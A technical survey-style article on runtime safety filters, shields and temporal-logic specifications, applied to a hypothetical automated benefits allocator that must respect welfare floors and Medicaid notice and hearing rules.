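# Shields, safety layers and control barrier functions as protection for human welfare

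## How a runtime filter works and what a welfare floor asks of it

A runtime filter checks each action an automated system proposes, before the action takes effect, and blocks or changes any that would break a rule. Control engineers developed such filters for machines that can do physical damage, such as cars, drones and walking robots. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the main designs and finds that they share a common structure despite their different names and mathematics. The best-known kinds include shields, which a computer derives from a rule written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events), and control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of what the rule allows.

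The rules in these applications concern quantities like distance, speed and height. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) wrote that engineers had so far built safety filters only for physical systems, and proposed extending them to harms such as financial ruin and psychological injury. If the extension works, a filter might also keep people above a minimum level of welfare, even when the system that makes decisions about them would score better by letting some of them fall below it.

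### The filter loop

At any moment the system is in some state, meaning the list of quantities that suffice to predict its behaviour: for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it. A decision-maker reads the state and proposes an action. The filter takes the state and the proposal together, works out where the proposal would lead, and either lets it through or puts another action in its place. The resulting action takes effect, the world moves to a new state, and the cycle begins again, many times a second in a vehicle and perhaps once a month in a welfare office. In symbols:

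u = φ(x, u_task)  and  x′ = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, u_task is the proposed action, φ is the filter and u is the action that takes effect. The function f gives the next state x′, and d stands for whatever the designer cannot predict, such as wind or another driver.

The decision-maker can be a person, a conventional program or a policy that a machine has learned by trial and error. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), an arbitrary control algorithm supplies a desired input, and only the filtered input reaches the race car. Because the filter does not depend on how the proposal arose or on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve, the design is attractive when the decision-maker is an optimiser that would gain by breaking the rule.

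### Why the filter must act early

An action that breaks no rule when it is taken can make a later breach unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate this with a car approaching stopped traffic. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the gap is only 30 metres, the car has not yet broken the rule "never touch the vehicle ahead", but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

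The safe set is the set of all states in which the rule holds, in this case every state with a gap above zero. An invariant set is a part of the safe set from which some available action always keeps the system inside that part. For the car, it contains the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. (Terminology varies. Hsu and colleagues call the larger region the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the smaller one.)

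A filter keeps the system inside the invariant set by blocking any action that would take it out. In this example, the car is 65 metres from the queue, still travelling at 20 metres per second, and the filter checks once a second. The filter rejects a proposal to accelerate by 3 metres per second, because a second later the car would be 43.5 metres away and would need about 53 to stop. It accepts a proposal to hold speed, which would leave the car 45 metres away and needing 40 to stop. One second later it rejects the same proposal and brakes instead, and the car stops 5 metres short of the queue.

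The filter can keep the system safe indefinitely by checking only one step ahead, because every state inside the invariant set offers some action that leads to another state inside it. Hsu and colleagues prove more generally that if a known fallback can keep the system safe from its starting state, and the filter blocks any action after which the fallback would fail, the system stays safe whatever the decision-maker proposes. The proof assumes that the filter's model covers everything that can happen.

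Some invariant set is usually easy to find, but it may be too restrictive to be useful, as with a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. Designers therefore ask for minimal intervention, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats as a formal property that a shield must have alongside correctness. This can mean intervening only when necessary, so that a filter with the largest possible invariant set overrides only actions that would leave the set. It can also mean changing each proposed action as little as possible, as the assisted-racing filter in *Safety with Agency* (2025) does with a human driver's actions. For most practical systems, the least restrictive filter cannot be computed. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables, so working filters use a smaller invariant set and intervene sooner than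 strictly necessary.

### A benefits allocator, a floor and a right

Suppose a public agency uses an automated system to divide a monthly budget of cash benefits and services, such as home care and housing support, among the households in its area. The agency estimates each household's welfare on a scale from 0 to 100 and scores the system on the total. This system is hypothetical, but researchers have studied similar problems. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that ration shared resources such as water, energy and road space, and treats the sum of individual welfare as one of several objectives an engineer might choose. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) formalises a problem in which a planner maximises population welfare subject to a budget and a minimum level of coverage. Coverage concerns how many people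 a programme reaches, so a planner can meet this minimum while some people, whether or not the programme reaches them, fare very badly.

A welfare floor is a minimum level below which no covered person may fall, however much others would gain. With a floor of 40, the rule is wᵢ ≥ 40 for every household i in every month, where wᵢ is that household's welfare. A household score can hide a neglected member, so the examples below treat each household as one person. As long as every household meets the floor, the allocator can maximize total welfare. A floor is therefore less demanding than the maximin rule, which ranks every outcome by the position of the worst-off person even when that person is doing well. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly distinguish human values, which belong in a system's objective, from human needs, which act as hard constraints.

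An individual right entitles a person to a particular kind of treatment. Suppose every household has a right to thirty days' notice and a hearing before the agency cuts a benefit. A household with a welfare score of 85 has this right as much as one at 41, and the allocator could violate it without lowering anybody's welfare. Unlike the floor, which limits how badly off people may end up, this right restricts what the agency does and in what order. To enforce it, the filter needs a record of the agency's past actions, because this month's welfare scores do not show whether the agency sent a notice.

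### A weight, an average limit and a check on every action

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for making a learning system safer into three categories: shaping its reward, constraining it with a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. These methods give very different protection when applied to the allocator. Consider an example with three households, a floor of 40 and two possible plans. The concentrated plan moves home care from household C, which has high needs and gains little per hour of care, to households A and B.

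| Plan | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60 | 60 | 45 | 165 |
| Concentrated | 80 | 80 | 20 | 180 |

If the allocator scores plans by their total alone, it picks the concentrated plan. The agency could add a penalty to the objective, subtracting w points for each point by which a household falls short of the floor. The concentrated plan then scores 180 − 20w, and the even plan wins once w exceeds 0.75. But if a new service can lift A and B to 95 each, the concentrated plan scores 210 − 20w, and a weight of 1 no longer protects C. With any fixed weight, the optimiser will still push someone below the floor if the gain elsewhere is large enough. The agency could choose a weight high enough to outweigh any possible gain, but only if it knew in advance how large that gain could be.

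Even then, the allocator would have to learn to avoid the penalty. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone with a negative reward for collisions. It collided repeatedly before learning to avoid the other drone, while a shielded version never collided and ended with similar rewards. The test used a small grid world with known rules, the easiest setting for a shield.

The constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a limit. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses actions, collects rewards and moves between states with known or unknown probabilities. The constrained version adds a cost, and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the usual aim as maximising reward while the expected discounted cost stays under a budget b:

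E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses another version of the constraint, which limits the long-run average cost per step. Suppose the agency uses this version for ten households and caps the average shortfall at 2 points. The allocator can comply by leaving C 20 points below the floor every month and keeping the other nine above it, because 20 points divided by ten households is 2. This plan satisfies the constraint as well as one in which all ten fall 2 points short.

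Averages also hide harm across time and chance. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that low early costs can offset high later ones, and good runs can offset bad ones. Discounting further reduces the weight of later harm. With γ = 0.9 per month, a 20-point shortfall twelve months away counts as less than 6 points. Gan and Mandal instead apply the limit afresh after every history the system could reach. In their smallest example, two starting points lead to the same later state, but only one permits any further cost. A policy without memory must refuse a rewarding action in both cases, while a policy with memory refuses it only where the stricter limit applies. The new limit is much stronger, but it still bounds an expected cost. If the agency defines that cost as an average over households, household C can still bear all of it.

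A runtime filter would predict that the concentrated plan leaves C at 20, compare that with the floor of 40, and reject the plan regardless of the total. The agency gives up 15 points of total welfare relative to the concentrated plan and can see exactly why. The filter protects C only because its rule covers each person separately. A filter that checked every action against the rule "mean welfare must be at least 40" would pass the concentrated plan, whose mean is 60. The filter also does not change what the allocator is trying to maximise, so if resources taken from C do more good elsewhere, the best plan that passes the check will tend to leave C at exactly 40, with no margin for error.

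### Specification, measurement, model and fallback

Every filter needs a specification of the rule, a measurement of the current state, a model of what actions lead to, and a fallback for when it rejects a proposed action. For a filter that keeps a car from hitting a wall, these are a minimum gap, a distance sensor, the equations of motion and the brakes. All four are harder to supply for a filter that protects human welfare.

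The specification has to define what counts as welfare, whom the floor covers and how long a dip may last before it counts as a breach. It also assumes that a score of 40 means the same thing for different people. Hall and colleagues classify social objectives by the comparisons between people that the available information supports. If an agency can compare only gains and losses, a weighted sum makes sense, but a common floor has no definite meaning because each person's scale may start from a different zero. The agency may therefore know enough to maximise total welfare without being able to say who has fallen below a minimum.

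Wellbeing can't be measured directly, so the agency must use a proxy such as income after rent. Hall and colleagues ask when decisions based on a proxy agree with decisions based on what the proxy stands for. Bajcsy and Fisac separate the true failure set, the states in which someone's critical need goes unmet, from the inferred failure set, the states in which the AI system assesses that this may have happened. Their guarantee covers only the inferred set, so it doesn't protect a family whose income looks adequate while one member gives up sleep and work to nurse another. Ordinary estimation error also matters when the allocator pushes people down to the limit. If estimates can be 5 points too high, a household at an estimated 40 may really be at 35.

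Welfare also has its own version of stopping distance, which the model must capture. A household with 600 euros in savings that loses a benefit and falls 200 euros short each month will use up its savings in three months. If a new claim takes four months, the household will spend the fourth below the floor even if it reapplies on the day of the cut. A filter must therefore block the cut for any such household with less than 800 euros, although nobody's welfare has yet changed. That calculation rests on assumptions about rents, processing times and how people respond, which are much less reliable than the physics of brakes. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. An optimiser can make the model's errors worse because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes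 a model predicts too optimistically. An allocator that searches thousands of plans for the highest score may therefore favour those in which the model overestimates how well a household will cope, and a filter that relies on the same model will pass them.

A safe fallback is also harder to find for a welfare agency. A car can brake and a drone can land, but an agency that stops acting also stops paying. It could repeat last month's allocation instead, but only while the money lasts. Suppose the agency needs 300,000 euros a month to hold every household at the floor, and its funding drops to 280,000 for three months each winter. It must then enter the winter with 60,000 in reserve. The filter therefore has to reject an autumn plan that spends the reserve on useful services, even though the plan pushes nobody below the floor when it takes effect. If funding cannot cover the floor even over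 the whole year, no invariant set exists for the filter to enforce. Könighofer and colleagues observe that designers cannot compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible, which here would mean lowering the welfare floor.

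## Writing welfare floors and rights in temporal logic

A filter can only check a rule that a program can evaluate, so someone has to write "no household may fall below 40" and "no cut without a hearing" as formulas. Temporal logic suits these rules because they concern the order and timing of events. Translating them also reveals choices that the English sentences leave open, and a few important rights can't be translated at all.

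### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one history at a time, as a sequence of steps such as days or months. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this household has housing". These are combined with the usual connectives, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". Temporal operators set when a statement must hold. G means "always" (now and at every later step), F means "eventually" (now or at some later step), X means "at the next step" and U means "until". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) lists the patterns that engineers use most, and these are easy to apply to a benefits office.

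| Sentence about a household | Formula |
|---|---|
| It always has housing | G housed |
| It eventually gets a visit from a caseworker | F visited |
| Every application eventually gets an answer | G(applied → F answered) |
| The visits never stop for good | G F visited |
| From some month on, it stays housed | F G housed |
| The agency does not cut its benefit until a hearing takes place | ¬cut U hearing |

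Precisely, φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1. The last formula in the table is therefore false if no hearing ever takes place, even if the agency never cuts anything. A right to keep a benefit until a hearing needs the weaker operator W, which does not require ψ ever to hold. The formula φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds quantities and deadlines. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) monitors robots using a version of STL in which a basic statement is an inequality on a measured signal and each temporal operator has a time window. If w is a household's welfare score and one step is a month, G[0,11](w ≥ 40) means that the score stays at or above 40 for twelve months, starting with this one. F[0,2](w ≥ 40) means that the score is at least 40 this month or in one of the next two.

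STL also comes with a robustness score ρ, which measures how comfortably a history meets a formula or how badly it misses:

- ρ(w ≥ 40) at month t is w(t) − 40.
- ρ(¬φ) is −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) is the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the window.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) is the largest value of ρ(φ) in the window.

A positive score means that the formula holds, a negative score means that it fails, and a score of zero does not settle which. A household that scores 52, 46, 43 and 47 over four months meets the floor with a robustness of 3, the margin in its worst month. The rule for the whole population joins one such formula per household with "and", so its robustness is the margin of the worst-off household in its worst month. An allocator that maximised this score would therefore follow the maximin rule, whereas a filter that enforces a floor needs only the score's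 sign. The score does not reflect how many households fall below the floor or for how long, so one household at 30 for a month and fifty households at 30 for a year both give −10.

### A legal right as a formula

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, gives its beneficiaries a right much like the one in the allocator example. The US government publishes the current rules in its online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). As of 17 August 2026, §431.211 in the eCFR's *Notice* rules requires an agency to "send a notice at least 10 days before the date of action". The eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* defines an action as including ending, suspending or reducing someone's benefits, and its date as the day the agency intends the change to take effect. §431.230 in the eCFR's *Procedures* protects a beneficiary who has received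 such a notice and asks for a hearing before that day. The agency must then keep the services running in full until the hearing has led to a decision.

Let one step be a day, and let k label one particular cut to one person's services. The proposition sentₖ is true on the day the agency sends a valid notice of that cut, and cutₖ on the day the cut takes effect. The notice rule becomes:

¬cutₖ W (sentₖ ∧ G[0,9] ¬cutₖ)

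The cut cannot happen before a day on which the agency sends the notice, nor on that day or the nine after it. The label k matters, because without it a letter about some other cut two years ago would satisfy the rule. The second rule becomes:

G((requestedₖ ∧ beforeₖ) → (¬cutₖ W (decidedₖ ∨ (lawₖ ∧ toldₖ))))

beforeₖ is true on every day before the date of action. The last bracket covers an exception in §431.230. The agency may go ahead once the hearing has established that the only issue is one of law or policy and the agency has promptly told the beneficiary so in writing. Both lawₖ and toldₖ stay true once they become true. Other exceptions, such as the five days' notice that suffices in cases of probable fraud, would need their own clauses.

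Suppose the agency sends a notice on 1 June for a cut on 11 June. A beneficiary who requests a hearing on 8 June keeps the services, and the agency must ordinarily make its final decision within 90 days, by 6 September. A beneficiary who waits until 12 June may still be in time to request a hearing, since a state can allow up to 90 days after the notice is mailed. But the cut has already taken effect, and the agency may restore the services but does not have to.

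Someone must still decide when sentₖ becomes true. The regulations define "send" as delivery by mail or in electronic form, so the ten days run from dispatch, and a letter that takes five days to arrive leaves the beneficiary half the time. The State of Indiana's *Timely Notice of Adverse Action*, a manual for caseworkers, adds three days for mailing, which would turn G[0,9] into G[0,12]. A valid notice must also clearly state the specific reasons for the cut and be accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. A filter that sets sentₖ to true whenever the mailing system logs a letter checks neither of these requirements. CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, explains that under the programme's new work requirement, a state that cannot verify someone's compliance must send a notice and allow 30 calendar days for a reply. That notice needs a separate proposition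 from the ten-day one because the two have different deadlines.

The word "pending" is also hard to formalize. An appeal becomes pending with a request, which the regulations define as a clear expression that the person wants to present their case. If a beneficiary posts a letter on 9 June and it arrives on 12 June, the programmer has to choose which date counts. The end of the appeal is even harder to define. An agency may dismiss a request if the person withdraws it or misses the hearing without good cause. Neither case produces a decision after a hearing, so the formula above would keep the services running forever. Adding dismissal to the last bracket fixes this but makes the filter depend on an official's view of what counts as good cause. Where a state holds local hearings, an adverse local decision ends the services even though the beneficiary can still appeal to the state agency,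 so a single definition of "pending" can't cover both the appeal and the services.

Perfect compliance with both formulas can also leave an eligible person without insurance. Another part of the eCFR defines "procedural disenrollment" as ending someone's Medicaid, after advance notice, for reasons unrelated to whether the state has found them eligible. The formulas also need updating when the regulations change. A June 2026 amendment, for example, set the exception for people whose mail comes back undeliverable to expire on 1 October 2034.

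### Three welfare floors

An agency that wants a welfare floor might have any of several rules in mind, such as "never below 40". The three below use monthly steps and apply to each household separately.

| Floor | Formula | Most time a household can spend below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never below the level | G(w ≥ 40) | None |
| Never below it for more than two months running | G F[0,2](w ≥ 40) | Two months in every three |
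| Lasting recovery within six months | G(w < 40 → F[0,6] G[0,11](w ≥ 40)) | Six months in every eighteen |

The strictest formula does not protect people who are already in trouble. If a household is at 35 when the system starts, the formula is false from the first step. A later bereavement or accident can also make it false, even if no allocation of benefits could have prevented the event. Once false, the formula stays false whatever the agency does next, so it gives the agency no reason to help that household rather than abandon it.

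Allowing two months below the level accommodates brief shocks but doesn't protect people for whom two months is too long. A tenant may face eviction after one missed payment, and a diabetic cannot go a week without insulin. The formula also permits a household to spend eight months of the year below 40, as long as it reaches 40 every third month. How far the score falls in the other months doesn't affect robustness. Monthly scores of 0, 0 and 41 have the same robustness as 39, 39 and 41, because F takes the best month in its window. An allocator under pressure to save money could satisfy the rule by rotating hardship among households.

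The third formula requires a recovery that lasts a year. This requirement is essential because without it the rule would be "whenever w falls below 40, it reaches 40 again within six months", which is logically the second floor with a longer limit. The six-month limit does not protect people who cannot wait that long, and it cannot be met for someone whose illness will keep them below 40 whatever care they receive. The agency must also decide what happens when a household leaves its register. If it deletes the household's formula, it will never record a breach for a person who dies in the fifth month of hardship.

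An agency could combine the floors, for example as G(w ≥ 20) ∧ G F[0,2](w ≥ 40), which lets welfare fall below 40 briefly but never below 20. This rule protects more people than either part alone, but it still excludes anyone who starts below 20.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. More precisely, any history that violates a safety property has a finite initial part after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it.

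The requirement "every patient referred for treatment is eventually treated", written G(referred → F treated), is a liveness property. A patient who has waited ten years might still be treated tomorrow, so a monitor can never report a breach, even if a scheduler postpones the patient forever. Replacing F with F[0,30] sets a 30-day deadline, and a monitor can report a breach if the patient is still untreated when it passes. The deadline gives the patient something to enforce, although 30 days may be the wrong limit for a particular illness.

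The distinction matters for monitors that watch a program and can only halt it before it breaks a rule, because Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has access to the steps taken so far, but not to the program's future steps or to other ways the run could have gone. When it halts the program, it therefore rejects every possible continuation of that finite record, and a rule that works by rejecting finite records is a safety property.

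*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with wider powers, which can halt a program, suppress an individual action or insert an action the program never proposed. Suppose the agency must eventually arrange a replacement whenever it cuts a person's home care. When the allocator proposes a cut, a halting monitor must either allow it and risk that no replacement ever comes, or block an allocator that would have arranged one next week. An edit automaton can hold the cut back until the allocator arranges a replacement, then release both actions. If the allocator never arranges one, the cut never takes effect. An edit automaton could enforce the Medicaid notice rule similarly, by suppressing a cut that lacks a notice, inserting the letter and releasing the cut ten days later.

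These powers extend only to actions that the monitor controls. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe. A filter in a benefits office can stop a payment or send a letter, but it cannot stop a landlord from raising the rent or a 30-day deadline from passing. All three welfare floors are safety properties, yet a monitor that could only halt the allocator would enforce none of them, because households lose welfare when the payments stop. "Treated within 30 days" has the same weakness, because the breach becomes visible when it is too late to prevent.

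The filter therefore has to predict whether the formula can still be satisfied. Wang, Yu and colleagues classify a partial history as "violated" as soon as no sequence of future control inputs could satisfy the formula. If treatment requires 14 days of preparation and the clinic has not begun by the end of day 16, the patient's 30-day deadline can no longer be met, even though it is two weeks away. Their model contains no disturbances, so a real clinic would have to start earlier to allow for staff illness or a cancelled session.

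The same calculation shows how long a monitor can safely wait between checks. If a household's welfare is 85 and can fall by at most 10 points a month, it cannot drop below 40 within four months, so the agency does not need to reassess the household until then. Checking less often saves battery power for a robot, and it would mean fewer intrusive assessments for a household if the agency could justify the figure of 10 points.

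### Equal treatment and the freedom to leave

Every formula so far passes or fails a single history. A right to equal treatment compares two. Suppose that two claimants would present the same relevant facts and differ only in surname. The right requires the same decision for both:

for all histories h and h′ that the system can produce: if facts(h) = facts(h′), then decision(h) = decision(h′)

Computer scientists call this kind of requirement, which applies to a set of histories together, a hyperproperty. No LTL formula can replace it. Suppose the agency grants Ms A's claim in one history and refuses Mr B's identical claim in another. Each history is acceptable alone, since the first could come from an agency that grants all such claims and the second from one that refuses them all. A formula that accepts both of these fair agencies must accept both histories, so it also accepts an agency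 that grants A's claim and refuses B's.

If A and B apply to the same agency in the same month, a formula can compare their entries within one history. When a claimant has no comparable applicant, it is harder to check whether a different surname would have changed the result. If the allocator is a program that the filter can run, the filter can rerun the allocator with a different surname and compare the two proposals. This test misses discrimination through a related fact, such as the postcode, unless the designer changes that too. Group fairness measures, such as equal approval rates, compare statistics over many cases.

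The freedom to leave or refuse raises a different problem, because it concerns things that a person could do but may never try. If a care home resident stays indoors all year and nobody records whether the front door is locked, her history is the same either way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, illustrate the general point with four statements about a car, of which LTL can express only the first: it will change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, it can change lanes, and it ought to change lanes.

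Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from branching time, in which each moment belongs to many possible histories. The branching logic CTL* can express "at every moment, there is a possible history in which the resident leaves". This is still too weak, since it holds if the manager might one day decide to let her out. Their analysis, which belongs to deontic logic (the logic of obligation), also includes agency. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history compatible with the agent's chosen action. On this basis, the resident is free to leave if at every moment she has an available action that gets her out, whatever everyone else does.

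A designer might avoid the extra machinery by adding the lock to the state and enforcing G unlocked. This keeps the door unlocked, but the resident still isn't free to leave if she would lose her only income by doing so. To cover such cases, the designer has to list in advance everything that could make an exit useless.

### Rights that someone can choose to use

Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, build this kind of option into the computation of a strategy. They use LTLf, a version of LTL for histories that end, and synthesis, which means computing a strategy that satisfies a formula however the environment behaves. A duty is a task that the agent must complete. A right is one that it may complete if it chooses. A strategy is "right-aware" if it meets two conditions:

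- Every run of the strategy fulfils the duty.
- After every partial history along the way, some strategy is available that would fulfil both the duty and the right.

In one example, a robot in a circular hallway has a duty to clean room A and a right to recharge fully. Either direction leads to the room, but only the route past the charging station leaves enough battery to reach the charger afterwards. A right-aware robot must take that route even if it never recharges.

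To compute such a strategy, the method first finds all the situations from which the agent can ensure that both tasks are completed. It then looks for a way to fulfil the duty without leaving that region, which plays a role similar to a filter's invariant set. In the worst case, the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, as it does in ordinary LTLf synthesis, so adding rights does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. With little extra computation, the method also produces the strategy that the agent switches to when it decides to use its right.

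In this framework the rights belong to the agent. The robot protects its own access to the charger, but nothing in the definition protects the people in the building. Existing theory can already express some rights of affected people. If a beneficiary can demand a hearing, the demand becomes a move by the environment, and the right becomes an ordinary duty of the agency, such as G(requested → F[0,90] decided). A right to do something oneself, such as leaving a care home, requires a deeper change to the definition. The second condition must then guarantee that the resident has a strategy that works against anything the agency's strategy allows the agency to do.

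A right is also harder to specify when many people hold it. A robot that uses its right competes with nobody, but a city with twelve emergency flats may be able to rehouse any one of a hundred tenants but not all of them. That city would still satisfy a formula that checks each tenant separately. For the right to hold after a fire in a tower block, the formula must require that the city can rehouse every group of tenants who might claim at once, which the city can do only by keeping more flats empty.

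People, unlike robots, can also be discouraged from using a right. Under §431.230, a beneficiary who keeps services during an appeal and then loses may have to repay the cost of those services. The option exists at every step, as the formula requires, but a household with no savings may be afraid to take it.

### Wellbeing as preserved agency

If options matter this much, a designer could try to define wellbeing in terms of them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) take this approach in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, defining agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to wellbeing. They argue that an AI system which only follows people's intentions can erode agency, because the system also shapes those intentions. A right to refuse gives little protection to someone whom the system has taught never to want to refuse. In their simulations, systems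 that could affect human values changed them drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

Their formalisation gives each person a set of goals g₁, …, gₖ. A function f values each goal by how useful it is for long-term wellbeing and how able the person is to achieve it. The person's agency is the sum of these values, and an action's effect on agency is the same sum one step later. Mitelut and colleagues recognise that under this sum a large gain in one goal could justify the complete loss of another. They therefore multiply the later value of any goal that has declined by a weight ζ:

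Σᵢ Uᵢ · f(gᵢ at t+1), where Uᵢ = 1 if goal i has not lost value and ζᵢ otherwise

The repair does not cover the case that prompted it. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 while destroying the other. The destroyed goal contributes ζ × 0 = 0 whatever the weight, so the action scores 25, which is still higher than the 20 from leaving both goals alone. The weight penalises only partial losses. With ζ = 0.5, for example, a goal that drops from 10 to 8 counts as 4.

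The full proposal sums these terms over everyone affected and adds the total to the reward that the system maximises. The system can then trade agency for other reward, which is also the weakness of a fixed penalty for breaching the floor. A filter would instead need a separate minimum, of the form G(f(gᵢ) ≥ c), for each person and each essential goal.

That formula is easy to write, but evaluating it requires f, which the proposal doesn't specify. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that most people judge the value of their current goals quickly and naturally, though not always correctly. Predicting how an action will affect those goals is harder. Asking people whether they feel in control would not be a reliable test, since Mitelut and colleagues argue at length that this feeling can be manipulated. Counting options would be simpler, but the count would include options people cannot use, such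 as flats that a family cannot afford. The paper proposes that AI systems should increasingly make these evaluations in place of humans, but the filter would then depend for its measurements on the kind of system it exists to restrain.

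## Computing a shield from a written rule

A filter has to determine whether the agency can still keep the rule after a proposed action, and working this out each time would be slow. The designer of a shield therefore runs a program in advance that computes, for every state in a finite model, which actions leave the agency able to keep the rule. At runtime the shield only looks up the answer.

### From a formula to a game

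The program first turns the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a history one step at a time and enters a failure state as soon as the history breaks the rule. The automaton stores just enough of the past to check the next step. For the floor that allows at most two consecutive months below 40, it counts the months in the current run below 40, so its states are 0, 1, 2 and "failed". The Medicaid notice rule needs twelve states: one before the agency sends the notice, nine that count down the remaining days on which a cut is forbidden, one in which the agency may cut, and failure. Standard algorithms can translate any LTL formula that expresses a safety property into such an automaton.

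The second ingredient is a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, this model is a coarse description with finitely many states. It must include everything that can happen in the real environment. It may also include things that never happen, which makes the shield stricter than necessary. The program then pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model, so the 12 states of the notice automaton and a model with 1,000 states give 12,000 pairs.

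These pairs are the states of a safety game. The decision-maker chooses an action, the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows, and the environment wins if play ever reaches a failure state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the guarantee hold for every outcome in the model, however unlikely. The winning region is the set of states from which the decision-maker can avoid failure forever, and it is the largest invariant set the model permits.

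Könighofer and colleagues describe how to find it by working backwards from failure:

1. Mark every failure state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

In symbols, if T(x, a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state x, and Dₙ is the set of states marked after n rounds, then:

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ {x : for every a, some x′ in T(x, a) lies in Dₙ}

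The computation ends when Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ, which is called a fixed point, and takes time proportional to the size of the game. The unmarked states are the winning region. In each of them, the shield permits every action whose possible outcomes all stay inside the region.

### A household with a reserve

Suppose a household holds a reserve of r units, where a unit is a few hundred euros. Each month the agency decides on a grant g of 0, 1 or 2 units, which arrives one month later, and p is the grant already on its way. The household needs 1 or 2 units a month, and nobody can predict which. The next state is:

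r′ = r + p − need  and  p′ = g

The rule is G(r ≥ 0), meaning the reserve must never go below zero. Counting any reserve above 4 as 4 keeps the model finite, with 15 states plus a failure state.

The first round of the computation marks the states in which a single bad month could push the household below zero. A need of 2 does this whenever r + p is less than 2, whatever the agency grants now, because the new grant arrives too late. The marked states are an empty reserve with nothing on the way, an empty reserve with 1 unit on the way, and a reserve of 1 with nothing on the way. The next round marks nothing, because a household with r + p of at least 2 gets through a bad month, and a grant of 2 brings its new total back to at least 2. The winning region is therefore r + p ≥ 2.

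To stay inside it after a bad month, the agency needs r + p − 2 + g ≥ 2, so the permitted grants are those with g ≥ 4 − (r + p).

| Reserve plus grant on its way | Permitted grants |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None is enough |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 or more | 0, 1 or 2 |

A household with r = 1 and p = 0 meets the floor today, but the agency can no longer guarantee that it will stay there. If the household needs 2 units this month, its reserve falls to −1 before any new grant can arrive. A household with r = 0 and p = 2 looks worse off but is safe, provided the agency grants 2 units every time the table requires it. A monitor that checked only the current reserve would wrongly rank the first household as safer.

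If the agency always makes the smallest grant the table permits to a household whose total is between 2 and 4, the next total is 4 minus what the household needed, so the next grant equals that need. An allocator trying to spend as little as possible would therefore grant each household the amount it needed the month before.

The closest example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* is a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The controller opens or closes an inlet valve, which must then stay in that position for at least three seconds. Each second, up to 2 litres can flow in and up to 1 litre can flow out. The game solved to compute the shield has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the controller could close the valve again.

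### Where to put the shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, such as grants of 1 or 2 for a household whose total is 3. The agent chooses from this list, so its reward is always for an action it selected. Könighofer and colleagues point out that some common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, while others are hard to adapt.

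A post-shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it would break the rule. It works with a finished policy even if nobody knows the policy's inner workings, which would suit an agency that buys its allocator from a supplier. But replacing actions can slow down learning, since the agent never observes what the replaced actions would have done. It can also lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action.

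Suppose the allocator proposes a grant of 0 and the shield pays 1 instead. The designer can penalize the proposal of 0, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the trained allocator will never make it. Or the designer can credit the proposal with the reward that followed. The allocator may then learn to propose 0 for everyone, because during training the shield always turned this into an acceptable grant. With either method, the shield must stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that took effect.

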